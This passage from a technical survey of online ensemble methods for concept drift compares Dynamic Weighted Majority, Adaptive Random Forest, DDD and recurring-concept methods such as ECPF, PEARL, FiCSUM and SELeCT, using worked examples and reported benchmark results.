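A member's weight is 0.5⁶ = 0.0156 after six penalised errors and 0.0078 after seven, so the seventh error leads to deletion. Because of the rescaling, only errors that the best member avoids count towards the seven. If every member is wrong, all weights halve and the rescaling restores them.

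Suppose an ensemble has 20 old members of weight 1, p is 500, and a drift reverses every label. The table shows the votes after each update, assuming that the old members stay wrong and that new members are right once they have trained on 500 examples.

| Examples since the drift | Weight of each old member | Old members together | New members together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 20 | 1 |
| 501 | 0.5 | 10 | 2 |
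| 1,001 | 0.25 | 5 | 3 |
| 1,501 | 0.125 | 2.5 | 3 |

The new members outvote the old ones after about 1,500 examples. Kolter and Maloof get the same figure without including the rescaling. They estimate that SEA, which gives every member one vote, would need at least 5,000 examples with 20 members and chunks of 500.

Milder drifts take longer to overcome. When θ drops from 10 to 7, the old members err on only 25.5% of inputs, so they need about 16 updates on average, or roughly 800 examples if p is 50, to be wrong on the required four. Thus p acts partly like a chunk size, although members still train on every example between updates.

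The published pseudocode mistakenly reduces the weights before it counts the vote, so on every p-th example the true label influences the prediction it is supposed to test. An implementation should count the vote first.

Kolter and Maloof tested the method on 50,000 examples of the threshold data, with θ at 8, 9, 7 and 9.5 and 10% of the training labels wrong. With naive Bayes members and p = 50, accuracy just before each of the later drifts was 96–98%, against 90–94% in the published results for SEA. SEA used a different kind of member, but both kinds learned the individual concepts about equally well on their own. The ensemble averaged 22 members, and limiting it to five barely lowered its accuracy. The gain was smaller on 1,685 real calendar entries, where the task was to predict details of a professor's meetings. Average accuracy was 54.9% with p = 1 and 52.8% with p = 50, compared with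 52.0% for a single naive Bayes model.

Dynamic Weighted Majority soon retains little of an old concept. In the threshold example, a member that still follows θ = 10 makes its seven errors in about 27 updates, or 1,400 examples at p = 50, and is removed. A member that survives longer does so partly because it has learned the new concept, since every member trains on every example.

### Adaptive Random Forest

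Adaptive Random Forest uses many Hoeffding trees, often 100, and makes them differ in two ways. First, it gives each tree its own random weight for each example, drawn from a Poisson distribution with mean 6. The tree counts the example as many times as its weight, so it ignores an example with a weight of 0. Second, each leaf can split only on a random subset of the M inputs, usually √M + 1 of them.

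The weights also make the trees grow faster, because 200 real examples count as about 1,200 in the formula for ε. The formula assumes independent examples, so counting the repeated ones overstates the evidence for a split.

Two detectors track each tree's errors, usually ADWIN set to two levels of sensitivity. When the more sensitive one issues a warning, the forest starts a new tree in the background, which learns from every example but does not vote. If the less sensitive detector then raises an alarm, the background tree replaces the old one. The forest weights each tree's vote in proportion to its accuracy since it joined, so outdated trees lose influence even before the alarm.

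The original tests used forests of 100 trees and test-then-train evaluation on ten artificial and five real streams. Other runs left out parts of the method to see what each contributed. The table gives average accuracy.

| Version | Artificial streams | Real streams |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 83.7% | 88.1% |
| No background trees, new trees start at the alarm | 83.8% | 88.2% |
| Equal votes | 83.7% | 88.1% |
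| No detectors, no replacement, equal votes | 75.9% | 86.5% |

Nearly all the gain came from replacing outdated trees. Background training and weighted votes made almost no difference to these averages, probably because a few untrained trees have little effect in an ensemble of 100. Replacing trees added 7.8 points on the artificial streams but only 1.6 on the real ones, where drift was presumably milder or rarer.

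The forest averaged 85.2% over all 15 streams, against 84.3% for Leveraging Bagging and 78.5% for plain online bagging, which resamples examples but never replaces a member. On one real stream, about forest cover, none of the ensembles beat the no-change predictor, which repeats the last label. The forest scored 92.3% there, and the no-change predictor would have scored about 95%.

The lead over Leveraging Bagging almost disappeared when labels arrived 1,000 examples late (80.5% against 80.4%). On a stream of fast-moving clusters, the same delay cut the forest's accuracy from 72.4% to 29.1%, slightly worse than always predicting the most common class. Late labels also delay the drift alarm, so the new tree it starts learns a concept that has already changed.

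The forest discards each tree it replaces, so it has to relearn a concept that returns. If a drift is severe enough to set off every tree's alarm, the forest keeps nothing it learned about the old concept. PEARL, a later method, adds a store of old trees to such a forest.

### Leveraging Bagging and Streaming Random Patches

Leveraging Bagging is the older and simpler method. It uses the same Poisson weights but lets every tree consider all inputs, gives every member an equal vote and trains no background trees. Each member has one ADWIN detector. When any detector detects a change, the ensemble resets its least accurate member, even if the change was detected in a different one. After a sudden drift, the least accurate member is likely to be among those that fit the old concept most closely, so the ensemble discards the members it would need if that concept returned.

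Streaming Random Patches keeps the weights, detectors, background trees and accuracy-weighted votes of Adaptive Random Forest, but each tree draws one random subset of inputs when it is created and uses it for every split. Using one subset per member also works when the members are not trees, and Gomes, Read and colleagues tested it with naive Bayes. If a drift affects only some inputs, the detectors of trees that do not use those inputs may not signal it, so those trees keep what they have learned.

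A tree with a poor subset of inputs cannot make up for it by growing. In the threshold example, a tree given only x1 and the noise input can never learn the boundary, whatever θ is. In *Hoeffding adaptive splitting trees for data stream classification with concept drift*, Assis, Barddal and Enembreck (2026) found that Streaming Random Patches and Leveraging Bagging had the lowest F1 right after each drift on this kind of data. They argue that drift changes which inputs matter, leaving too much weight with trees built on the wrong ones. That cannot be the cause, because only the threshold moves in these streams. Poor subsets may explain part of the result for Streaming Random Patches, but not for Leveraging Bagging, which uses all inputs.

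### Diversity before and after a drift

The random weights and input subsets make the members disagree, which helps an ensemble only if they make different errors. A common measure of this for two classifiers is Yule's Q statistic:

Q = (N₁₁N₀₀ − N₀₁N₁₀) / (N₁₁N₀₀ + N₀₁N₁₀)

N₁₁ is the number of examples both classifiers get right, N₀₀ is the number both get wrong, and the other two are the numbers that only one gets right. Suppose two classifiers are each right on 90 of 100 examples. Q is (81 − 81)/(81 + 81) = 0 if they share one error, and 0.998 if they share nine. A low average Q over all pairs means high diversity.

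The mean λ of the Poisson weights controls the ensemble's diversity. With λ = 1, a member skips 37% of the examples. With λ = 0.005, it skips 99.5%, so after 1,000 examples it has learned from about five. Such members differ greatly, but each has learned the concept only roughly.

Minku, White and Yao found in *The Impact of Diversity on On-line Ensemble Learning* that low-diversity ensembles had lower test errors before a drift. High-diversity ensembles did better shortly after a drift, especially a severe one. Long after the drift, diversity mattered less, and high diversity did not speed up the eventual recovery. Because its members are trained sparsely, a high-diversity ensemble learns the old concept only roughly and has less to unlearn, but it also learns the new concept slowly.

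### DDD: four ensembles for one drift

Minku and Yao, in *DDD*, turned this finding into a method called Diversity for Dealing with Drifts. In stable periods DDD trains two ensembles, one with low diversity (λ = 1), which makes all the predictions, and one with high diversity, which stays silent. A detector watches the errors of the first. After an alarm, DDD does the following:

1. It keeps both ensembles as "old" and starts a new one of each kind.
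2. It trains the old high-diversity ensemble with λ = 1 from then on, so that it learns the new concept at full speed.
3. It combines the votes of three ensembles (old low, old high and new low), weighted by their accuracy since the alarm.
4. It returns to normal when the new low-diversity ensemble is more accurate than both old ones, or when the old high-diversity ensemble is clearly ahead and takes over as the main one.

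If the alarm was false, the old low-diversity ensemble is still accurate and soon gains weight. A method that resets at every alarm would have to relearn the concept.

Minku and Yao first compared the ensembles on artificial streams to see which did best. They started the new ensembles exactly when the drift began.

| Drift | Most accurate soon after it begins | Most accurate later |
|---|---|---|
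| Sudden, few labels change | Old, high diversity | Old, high diversity |
| Sudden, most labels change | New, low diversity | New, low diversity |
| Slow | Old, low diversity, sometimes level with old, high diversity | Old, high diversity, sometimes level with new, low diversity |

The old high-diversity ensemble was as good as the new one in half of the problems with a sudden, severe drift, so it is the safest choice when the type of drift is unknown.

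They then tested DDD on 54 streams, made from six artificial problems with three severities and three speeds of drift each. Each stream had 1,000 or 2,000 examples and one drift, which changed the labels of 11% to 80% of the input space. The ensembles had 25 decision trees, and every test was run 30 times. They mainly compared DDD with EDDM, which uses the same detector but resets the ensemble at an alarm. After the drift, DDD was more accurate than EDDM in 45% of the comparisons, similar in 48% and worse in 7%. Where few labels changed, it was more accurate in 67% and worse in none, while in severe drifts it was more accurate in 38% and worse in 20%. Compared with Dynamic Weighted Majority, DDD was more accurate in 59% and worse in 15%.

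Two design choices make these results look better than an operator should expect. Minku and Yao picked the diversity level for each problem by its accuracy just after the drift, which nobody knows in advance. They also set the detector to react early, and some of DDD's wins came from false alarms that forced EDDM to start again. On real electricity prices the detector raised too few alarms, so in most of those runs they forced one every 5 or 45 examples. DDD also came out ahead there, but that result is weak evidence of how it would do with a working detector.

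DDD used only about 1.2 times as much time and memory as EDDM, because it kept all four ensembles only for limited periods. It retains at most the concept before the last alarm, and only until DDD returns to normal operation. During that time, the old ensembles are already learning the new concept. Minku and Yao state that DDD does not yet exploit recurring drift and propose adding a memory.

### Trees that also split on an alarm

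The most recent advance changes the trees that make up the ensemble. A Hoeffding tree tries to split a leaf at fixed intervals, whether or not anything has changed. An earlier design, LAST, puts a change detector in each leaf and splits when the detector fires. Assis and colleagues explain that LAST works poorly in ensembles because, early in a stream, all trees are single leaves with nearly identical predictions, so their detectors fire at about the same time and the trees grow alike. Their new trees try to split at intervals under the usual test, and also split whenever a leaf's detector fires and some input gives a gain.

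They tried these trees in five ensembles of 100 members on 13 real and 24 artificial streams. On real data, the better version, in which the detectors watch the mix of classes in each leaf, beat Hoeffding trees in 75% of cases, while LAST did in 38%. The largest gain in F1 was 16 points, on a stream with ten classes, and two other streams with many classes gained about 10. The median gain was close to zero, and the trees also differed little on real streams with two classes and on artificial streams. After each artificial drift, the ensembles recovered to a similar level whichever trees they used. The new trees therefore improved accuracy on hard problems with many classes but did not speed up recovery from drift.

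Assis and colleagues recommend pairing them with ARTE, a forest that picks split points at random and resets a tree after a drift alarm without training a background tree. That combination needed less time and memory than Adaptive Random Forest or Streaming Random Patches with ordinary Hoeffding trees.

### Choosing between online and chunk-based ensembles

An online ensemble is preferable when labels arrive one at a time, soon after the predictions, and drift is so sudden or frequent that waiting for a chunk would cause many errors. If labels arrive in batches, such as a month of confirmed fraud cases, it loses most of its speed advantage. Chunk-based ensembles can also use learners that do not update an existing model, and the ensembles that leave their members unchanged preserve old concepts better. For example, Learn++.NSE still had its old models when the checkerboard pattern returned,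 while a forest would probably have replaced its trees by then.

Updating every member on every example also takes time. On a 40-core machine, Adaptive Random Forest with 100 trees took an average of 1,904 seconds per stream, or 703 seconds when the trees trained in parallel. Leveraging Bagging took 2,775 seconds and plain online bagging took 949 seconds. Adaptive Random Forest with only ten trees took 261 seconds. These methods still need little computing time compared with tabular foundation models, which were more accurate in Verma and colleagues' tests.

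A Hoeffding tree's memory use grows with its number of leaves. With ten inputs of ten values each and five classes, a leaf that considers four inputs stores 4 × 10 × 5 = 200 counts, or 1.6 kilobytes at eight bytes each. In tests by Assis and colleagues, the Hoeffding trees of an Adaptive Random Forest averaged 684 nodes, about half of them leaves. A forest of 100 such trees would need about 55 megabytes, or twice that if every tree had an equally large background tree.

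This is little memory for a server, but Lourenço, Rodrigo and colleagues (2025), in *On-device edge learning for IoT data streams*, put the memory of the smallest sensor devices at 100 kilobytes to 1 megabyte. Such a device could run a few small trees, or Dynamic Weighted Majority with five naive Bayes members. Lourenço, Rodrigo and colleagues also point to methods that keep the still-correct parts of the old concept by pruning only the branches a drift has affected, instead of replacing the whole tree.

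## Storing past models and recognising a concept that returns

A forest that replaces its outdated trees has to relearn a returning concept from new labels. Learn++.NSE avoids this by keeping every model in the vote, but it has to score all of them on every chunk. Other methods keep past models in a pool, where most of them don't vote, and look for a suitable one when the concept changes. The operator has to decide what to store, how to recognise a returning concept, and when to merge or delete entries.

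### What to store

A system that reuses past models must store at least the models themselves. It can then test each one on recent examples to see whether it fits the present concept, but this requires labels. If the system also stores a sample of each model's training data, it can compare past inputs with current ones, but the sample takes more memory. A statistical summary takes less space but misses whatever it does not measure. For example, the mean and standard deviation of each input can stay the same when two inputs that used to rise together start to move in opposite directions. GraphPool, a method from 2018, therefore also stores how the inputs vary together within each class.

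With ten inputs, a sample of 100 examples contains 1,000 input values. FiCSUM's fingerprint, the most detailed summary described below, takes 364 numbers. The classifier itself usually needs far more memory than either.

### RCD: comparing samples of inputs

RCD, the Recurring Concept Drifts framework, stores a sample of training examples with each classifier. When its drift detector issues a warning, RCD starts collecting new examples in a buffer. If the detector then raises an alarm, RCD compares the buffer with each stored sample. If it finds a match, it reuses the corresponding classifier. Otherwise, it adds a new one to the pool.

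The test compares the buffer with a stored sample using nearest neighbours. Suppose each has 100 examples. The test mixes them and finds the few closest neighbours of every example. If both samples come from the same distribution, about half of those neighbours belong to the example's own sample. If the distributions differ, the share is higher, and a share well above what chance allows rules out a match. But with small samples, the test may miss a real difference and accept the wrong concept.

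Like other methods that monitor inputs, RCD misses changes that affect only the labels. In the threshold example, it therefore cannot distinguish the model for θ = 10 from the one for θ = 7.

Anderson, Koh and colleagues (2019), in *Recurring Concept Meta-learning for Evolving Data Streams*, tested RCD on an artificial stream where only the labelling rule changes. RCD reached 79.0% accuracy, and their own method, ECPF, reached 99.7%. Across five artificial streams, RCD took 5 to 38 times as long as ECPF and used 2 to 8 times as much memory.

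### ECPF: an old and a new classifier side by side

ECPF, the Enhanced Concept Profiling Framework, recognises a concept by the accuracy of stored classifiers on recent labels. After the first drift it always runs two classifiers, one recalled from the pool and one new:

1. At a warning, both classifiers stop training and ECPF collects the new examples in a buffer.
2. At an alarm, ECPF stores whichever classifier has been more accurate since the previous drift.
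3. It tests every stored classifier on the buffer and makes a copy of the most accurate one.
4. It trains a new classifier on the buffer.
5. The copy and the new classifier both train on later examples, and the one with the higher accuracy since the alarm makes the predictions.

If the recalled classifier is wrong for the current concept, the new one soon becomes more accurate. ECPF trains a copy of the recalled classifier, so the original is not trained on the wrong concept. Anderson and colleagues argue that ECPF is therefore at least as accurate as a method that resets at every alarm. But when the recalled classifier is wrong, this is true only after the new one overtakes it, because the recalled classifier makes the predictions until then.

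The earlier version, in Anderson, Koh and Dobbie's *CPF*, had neither safeguard. It chose one classifier when drift occurred and trained the original rather than a copy.

The 2019 tests used streams with 400 sudden drifts, spaced 2,500 examples apart. Each stream had three to five concepts, which returned in a fixed order. The table gives average accuracy over 30 runs.

| Artificial stream | ECPF | CPF | RCD | Adaptive Random Forest |
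|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan decisions | 82.2% | 78.2% | 65.4% | 69.9% |
| Circle that changes size | 93.4% | 93.3% | 90.8% | 94.9% |
| Digits on a display | 72.1% | 70.8% | 65.4% | 61.8% |
| Clusters of points | 83.1% | 78.1% | 79.6% | 89.4% |
| Simple rules, only labels change | 99.7% | 98.3% | 79.0% | 99.0% |

ECPF was more accurate than the forest by more than 10 points on two streams and less accurate by 6 on another. On eight real streams the forest was generally the most accurate. ECPF came second, never more than 4 points behind, and took less than a sixth of the time. The evidence that reusing past models improves accuracy is therefore much weaker on real data, where changes may be gradual and old concepts may not return.

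In their 2023 review, *A survey on machine learning for recurring concept drifting data streams*, Suárez-Cetrulo, Quintana and Cervantes note that CPF did well on synthetic data with clear recurrence but could not outperform RCD on real benchmarks. They suggest that CPF's preference for older models may not suit concepts that evolve. The choice of benchmarks may also be a reason. Gunasekara and colleagues note that nobody knows exactly which concepts return in the electricity and sensor streams, two of the most popular benchmarks.

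Running a new classifier alongside the old one, as ECPF does, doesn't make up for an oversensitive detector on every stream. With an artificial detector that raised its alarm exactly 60 examples after each drift, ECPF scored 73.1% on the digits and CPF 71.7%. With a real detector, which raised 993 alarms for ECPF and 1,607 for CPF instead of 400, the scores fell to 71.4% and 61.1%. On the clusters, however, the same detector lowered ECPF's score by 10.8 points and CPF's by only 4.

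### How many labels recognition needs

Suppose two stored models have true accuracies on the present concept that differ by γ. Score each labelled example +1 if only the better model is right, −1 if only the worse one is right, and 0 otherwise. The average score should be close to γ, and the operator picks the wrong model only if it comes out at zero or below. Hoeffding's bound limits the probability of that to

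exp(−nγ²/2)

after n labels. Setting this to δ gives

n = 2 ln(1/δ) / γ²

If the permitted chance of choosing the wrong model is δ = 5%, telling the right stored model from a wrong one takes about 270 labels when their accuracies differ by 15 points, and about 2,400 when they differ by 5. With 20 wrong models, each comparison is allowed only a twentieth of that chance of error, and the 15-point case takes about 530 labels.

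The second case matters less because a wrong choice causes only 5 extra errors per 100 predictions instead of 15. If the operator cannot tell the models apart and picks one at random, the average is 2.5 extra errors per 100. The chosen model also keeps learning and may close a gap of 5 points before 2,400 labels arrive. The errors still add up over time, and using the worse model for 2,400 predictions would cause 120 extra errors. It therefore makes sense to start with whichever model is ahead and keep comparing.

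Hoeffding's bound covers the worst case, and recognition often needs far fewer labels. In the threshold example, the models for θ = 10 and θ = 7 differ on 25.5% of inputs, and one labelled example from those inputs rules out the wrong model. The chance of seeing no such example in 11 labels is 0.745¹¹, or 4%, whereas the bound requires 92 labels. This helps to explain how ECPF can work with a buffer of 60 examples, even though the bound alone would guarantee the right choice from that buffer only if the models' accuracies differed by at least about 32 percentage points.

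### Conceptual equivalence

Two stored models may also turn out to describe the same concept. Conceptual equivalence, an idea from the 2006 method RePro, treats two classifiers as versions of one concept if they make nearly the same predictions over a period. ECPF uses a variant that compares their errors:

Sim(a, b) = share of buffered examples on which a and b are both right or both wrong

If the similarity of two models, Sim, reaches a limit m, usually 0.95, ECPF keeps the one with the better overall accuracy and deletes the other. Two models count as agreeing on an example if both are right or both are wrong, so with more than two classes they can agree while giving different wrong answers.

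In the threshold example, the models for 10 and 7 agree on 74.5% of inputs, so ECPF keeps both. The models for 10 and 9.5 agree on just over 95%, so it merges them, which lowers accuracy by at most 5 percentage points. Merging is riskier when a class is rare. The model for θ = 3 labels only 4.5% of inputs positive, so it agrees 95.5% of the time with a model that always predicts negative. At m = 0.95, ECPF could treat the two as one concept. For fraud or other rare events, the operator should therefore measure agreement separately on each class.

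### PEARL: swapping back trees that were active together

PEARL extends Adaptive Random Forest by recalling individual trees, whereas the methods so far recall one classifier for a whole concept. It stores every tree that the forest replaces. When a voting tree's detector issues a warning, PEARL selects candidates from the stored trees and tests them alongside the usual background tree. If the detector then raises a drift alarm, PEARL replaces the voting tree with the most accurate of these trees.

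Testing thousands of stored trees would take too long, so PEARL first looks for trees that used to vote together. It records each past line-up of the forest as a string with one digit per tree, 1 if the tree was voting and 0 if it was not. Suppose the first three of five trees are voting, so the line-up is 11100, and the second tree drifts. PEARL looks for the most similar past line-up in which the second tree was not voting, such as 10110. The fourth tree voted in that line-up but is not voting now, so it becomes a candidate to replace the second.

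PEARL also counts how often each tree replaces another. If tree A has been replaced by tree B six times and by tree C twice, PEARL selects B with a probability of 75% the next time A issues a warning. It switches to these counts once recalled trees make up a large enough share of recent replacements, and goes back to comparing sets of active trees if that share drops. At regular intervals it subtracts 1 from every count. Counts for rare replacements fall to zero, and PEARL deletes trees that have no remaining connection to others.

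When a concept only partly returns, recalling single trees lets the ensemble bring back some trees and leave the rest of the forest unchanged. The drawback is that the store can be large. In its published tests, PEARL had 60 voting trees and room for 9,600 stored ones. If each stored tree were as large as those in the earlier memory estimate for Adaptive Random Forest, a full store would take about 5 gigabytes.

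PEARL was more accurate on average than Adaptive Random Forest in those tests. The tests also measured cumulative accuracy gain, the sum of the differences in accuracy at regular checkpoints. This sum grows with the length of the stream, so a steady lead of half a percentage point over 400 checkpoints gives a gain of 200. Only the average difference shows how many errors PEARL avoids.

### FiCSUM: a fingerprint of many measures

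Comparing inputs misses changes in the labels, while comparing error rates can confuse two concepts on which a model makes equally many errors. FiCSUM (Halstead, Koh and colleagues, 2021, *Fingerprinting Concepts in Data Streams with Supervised and Unsupervised Meta-Information*) therefore combines both kinds of evidence in a fingerprint.

FiCSUM takes the latest 75 examples and treats the values of each input as a series. It adds four more series: the true labels, the predicted labels, the errors, and the distances between errors. For each series it calculates 13 measures, including the mean, the standard deviation, the skew and how strongly each value depends on the previous one. With ten inputs, this gives 182 measures. For each concept, FiCSUM stores the mean and standard deviation of every measure over time.

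To compare two fingerprints A and B, FiCSUM multiplies every measure by a weight and calculates the cosine similarity, which is 1 when the two lists of numbers are proportional:

Sim(A, B) = (WA · WB) / (‖WA‖ ‖WB‖)

Measures that are stable within a concept and differ between concepts get a higher weight. A change of 0.1 is strong evidence of drift in a measure that normally varies by 0.001, but it is within the normal variation of a measure that varies by 0.5.

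FiCSUM uses a detector that tracks the similarity between the latest examples and the current concept. After an alarm, FiCSUM runs every stored classifier on the latest 75 examples and builds a fingerprint from the results. A stored concept qualifies if the similarity is within two standard deviations of its usual value for that concept, and FiCSUM picks the most similar one that qualifies. If none qualifies, it starts a new concept. Because some of the 75 examples may predate the drift, it repeats the search 75 examples later.

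Halstead and colleagues measured two things. The first is kappa, which corrects accuracy for chance:

κ = (accuracy − chance accuracy) / (1 − chance accuracy)

Kappa measures how much accuracy improves on guessing, so an accuracy of 90% where guessing would give 50% is a kappa of 0.8. C-F1 measures how well the system recognises concepts. Suppose rain lasts for 1,600 examples and one stored model is active for 1,000 examples, 800 of them during rain. The model's precision for rain is 80% and its recall is 50%, so its F1 is 0.62. C-F1 takes the highest F1 that any stored model achieves for each true concept and averages these scores.

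The table compares FiCSUM with a single Hoeffding tree that resets at every alarm, RCD, and an Adaptive Random Forest of ten trees.

| Stream | Resetting tree, κ | RCD, κ | FiCSUM, κ | Forest, κ | FiCSUM, C-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex of mosquitoes, by temperature | 0.94 | 0.69 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| Spoken Arabic digits | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Handwriting | 0.84 | 0.54 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.64 |
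| Wine | 0.21 | 0.06 | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.71 |
| Survey on contraception | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Artificial trees, inputs change | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.94 |
| Artificial planes, inputs change | 0.42 | 0.06 | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.78 |
| Artificial clusters | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| Artificial simple rules | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.96 |

Good recognition did not always improve the predictions. On the artificial planes, FiCSUM had a C-F1 of 0.78 and the resetting tree only 0.18, yet both had a kappa of 0.42. FiCSUM's kappa was more than 0.1 above the resetting tree's only on the artificial trees and clusters. The forest had the best or equal best kappa on seven of the nine streams. RCD did worse than the resetting tree on every stream, including those where the inputs changed, so ignoring labels cannot be the only reason for its poor results.

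The real streams also favoured recalling past classifiers. To make concepts return, the researchers repeated each one nine times, so most of the data in a later period had already appeared in an earlier one. A recalled classifier therefore received many examples it had already been trained on.

The fingerprint avoided the worst failures of simpler measures. On the artificial planes, error rates alone gave a C-F1 of 0.31, inputs alone 0.95 and the full fingerprint 0.75. On the simple rules, the order reversed, with 0.98 for error rates, 0.48 for inputs and 0.91 for the fingerprint. An operator who knows which kind of drift to expect can do better with a few suitable measures. Using fewer measures would also save time, since FiCSUM took 14 times as long as the resetting tree on the mosquito data.

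### SELeCT: a running probability for each stored concept

RCD, ECPF and FiCSUM search the pool only after an alarm. If the detector misses a drift, the present model stays in use even when a stored one would be better. SELeCT, which Halstead, Koh and colleagues (2022) present in *A Probabilistic Framework for Adapting to Changing and Recurring Concepts in Data Streams*, scores every stored concept on every example:

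probability of a concept ∝ prior × likelihood

The likelihood measures how well the latest examples fit the concept's fingerprint. The prior comes from counts of past changes between concepts. Suppose winter has been followed by spring six times and by a storm period twice, so the priors are 0.75 and 0.25. If the latest data have a likelihood of 0.2 under spring and 0.5 under storm, multiplying prior by likelihood gives 0.15 for spring and 0.125 for storm. Spring is therefore slightly more probable, even though the data alone favour storm. SELeCT keeps separate counts for stable periods and for periods when a detector signals drift.

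SELeCT switches concepts only when another candidate's average probability over recent examples exceeds the current concept's by more than a Hoeffding bound. If it switched to the most probable concept at every step, noise would make it jump back and forth. One candidate always represents only the latest examples, so that the system can recognise a new concept.

The tests of SELeCT used seven streams, each with two to six concepts that appeared three times. They compared SELeCT with a system that was always given the true concept 100 examples after a change, and with a single tree that never reset. The table gives averages over the seven streams.

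| Method | κ | C-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| True concept known after 100 examples | 0.74 | 0.95 |
| SELeCT | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| FiCSUM | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| Dynamic Weighted Majority | 0.66 | 0.39 |
| CPF | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Single tree, never reset | 0.60 | 0.39 |
| RCD | 0.55 | 0.35 |

SELeCT achieved most of the improvement possible with perfect recognition. Its lead over FiCSUM grew when changes were slow. When each change in the mosquito data was spread over 2,500 examples, FiCSUM's kappa fell from 0.93 to 0.76 and SELeCT's fell from 0.94 to 0.87. SELeCT's continuous search did not make it slower than FiCSUM, as it averaged 1,406 seconds per run and FiCSUM averaged 1,452.

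CPF also beat RCD on all four real datasets in this test, in contrast to the surveys' remark about real benchmarks. The researchers had arranged these datasets so that concepts returned. RCD and CPF ran in different software from the other methods, so small differences between these two and the others mean little.

Removing the rule that delays switching lowered SELeCT's average kappa from 0.72 to 0.66 and its C-F1 from 0.92 to 0.82. Without merging, kappa hardly changed and C-F1 fell to 0.90.

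### When to merge and when to delete

A pool that never shrinks makes every search slower and, as the calculation with 20 wrong models shows, increases the number of labels needed to find the right model. SELeCT merges two concepts when the correlation between their probabilities over time is above 0.95. GraphPool merges concepts whose inputs are similar according to a likelihood test.

ECPF gives each stored model points and deletes the model when they reach zero. A model starts with f points, usually 15, gains f each time ECPF reuses it, and loses one at every drift where ECPF does not reuse it. When ECPF merges two models, the remaining one gets the points of both.

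With f = 15, ECPF deletes a model that it never reuses after 15 drifts. In a stream with one drift a week, it would delete a winter model long before the next winter. False alarms also count as drifts, so at 2.5 alarms per real drift, the model lasts for only six real drifts. The operator should therefore set f higher than the number of drifts expected before the slowest concept returns or, as Anderson and colleagues suggest, delete the model with the fewest points only when memory runs out. A larger f leaves more models to test at each alarm.

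### Predicting the next concept

All the methods above react after the change has begun, because they need new examples to recognise the concept. On the simple rules, ECPF scored 98.5% with the artificial detector that waited 60 examples and 99.7% with a real detector that reacted faster. With the slower detector, ECPF made 30 more errors in each period of 2,500 examples, even though it had seen the concepts many times before.

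A system that knew the order in which concepts usually appear could prepare the next model in advance. According to Suárez-Cetrulo and colleagues, RePro introduced a Markov chain to predict the next concept, and GraphPool uses one too. The chain records how often each concept has followed each of the others. If B followed A in 8 of 10 cases, the chain gives B an 80% probability of coming after A, regardless of what came before A.

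The chain gives the likely next concept but not when the change will happen. Nacre, a 2021 method, also predicts the time. One part stores and recalls models using PEARL, a second predicts when the next drift will occur from the lengths of earlier periods, and a third combines the two to switch models around the predicted time.

Such a forecast has to be accurate to be useful. In the threshold example, switching from the θ = 10 model to the θ = 7 model too early or too late causes 25.5 errors for every 100 examples between the switch and the true change. A system that reacts 100 examples after the change therefore makes about 26 errors. A forecast does better only if it misses the true time by fewer than 100 examples, which is plausible for a factory's shift change but not for the weather.

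Evidence that the order of concepts helps is weak so far. When Halstead and colleagues replaced SELeCT's learned priors with equal ones, average kappa fell by less than 0.01 and C-F1 by 0.02. Their streams had little order to learn from, since each had at most 17 changes and even the most likely successor of a concept had a probability of only about 46%. A stream whose concepts repeat many times in a strict cycle would be a fairer test of prediction.

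Predictions of when drift will occur have somewhat better support. Gunasekara and colleagues report that ProSeed, which predicts drifts from the pattern of intervals between past ones, did better than purely reactive detectors when that pattern repeated. A later method, MDP, was more accurate than ProSeed. It makes the detector more sensitive when conditions resemble those of past drifts and less sensitive otherwise. Adjusting sensitivity based on a forecast is safer than switching models, because a wrong forecast leads at worst to a few false alarms or a slower reaction.

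### Failures and their signs

If an alarm comes late, the buffer contains examples from both sides of the change, and the system may store them as one concept. The old and new models score more alike on such a sample, as they do on a chunk with a drift inside it. If 40% of the examples follow θ = 10 and 60% follow θ = 7, the gap between the two models is 5 points instead of 25.5. The number of labels required by Hoeffding's bound is inversely proportional to the square of the gap, so it rises 25-fold. An entry may be mixed if the system recalls it around alarms but drops it once the new concept has settled. FiCSUM guards against mixed entries by leaving the newest examples out of the stored fingerprint. An operator can also guard against them by storing a model only after it has been stable for a while.

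A recalled model is a poor match for the current concept when its accuracy on the first new labels is clearly below the accuracy recorded when it was last in use, or when another alarm soon follows the recall. In ECPF, a wrong match also shows when the new classifier becomes more accurate than the recalled one. If the system has no second classifier, the operator can train a new model and compare the two on the same labels. If the recalled model kept training, the stored original may also be damaged, unless the system had made a copy.

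A pool of past models can fill with near-duplicates. It grows with every alarm although the operator knows of only a few concepts, and the system keeps switching between entries that give almost the same answers. Frequent false alarms are a common cause. Another is a rule that treats every batch as a new concept, which is how Suárez-Cetrulo and colleagues describe GraphPool and Learn++.NSE. Each duplicate sees only part of the data for its concept, so none becomes as accurate as one shared model would. Raising the detector's alarm level reduces the number of new entries, and lowering m merges more of the existing ones. If m is too low, distinct concepts end up in one entry, and accuracy drops on a concept that the system used to handle well, even though it reports a match.

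## Adapting old models to new data

The pool methods described so far work best when an old concept returns almost unchanged. Suppose instead that the threshold moves to 8.5, a value new to the stream, and the pool holds the models for θ = 7 and θ = 10. The model for 7 is wrong on 11.6% of inputs and the model for 10 on 13.9%, so no vote between them does better than 88.4%. Yet the two models agree on most inputs and are right wherever they agree, because every point below the line at 7 is still positive and every point above the line at 10 is still negative. Several methods start from this partial knowledge when training on the new data.

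### TIX: old predictions as new inputs

*Tackling concept drift by temporal inductive transfer* (Forman, 2006) proposes Temporal Inductive Transfer (TIX), which leaves the old models unchanged. When a labelled chunk arrives, TIX runs every stored model on it, adds each model's output to the examples as an extra input, and trains a new model on the extended examples. At θ = 8.5, a decision tree can first split on the two old models' outputs to classify the 74.5% of the square where they agree. It can then use its remaining splits on the band where they disagree, which contains about 51 of every 200 examples.

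The new model can also learn to reverse an old model's output. After the property news reader buys a house, every label flips, so the old model is always wrong. An ensemble that weights votes by accuracy would discard the old model, but a tree that splits on its output classifies every example correctly.

Sun and colleagues point out that if all the models are linear, TIX amounts to a weighted vote. The weights come from the same fit as the new model instead of from each old model's separate error rate. They also describe Dynamic Integration of Classifiers, another way to use an old model only where it is right. For each new input, this method finds the most similar examples in the latest chunk and gives more weight to the models that did well on them.

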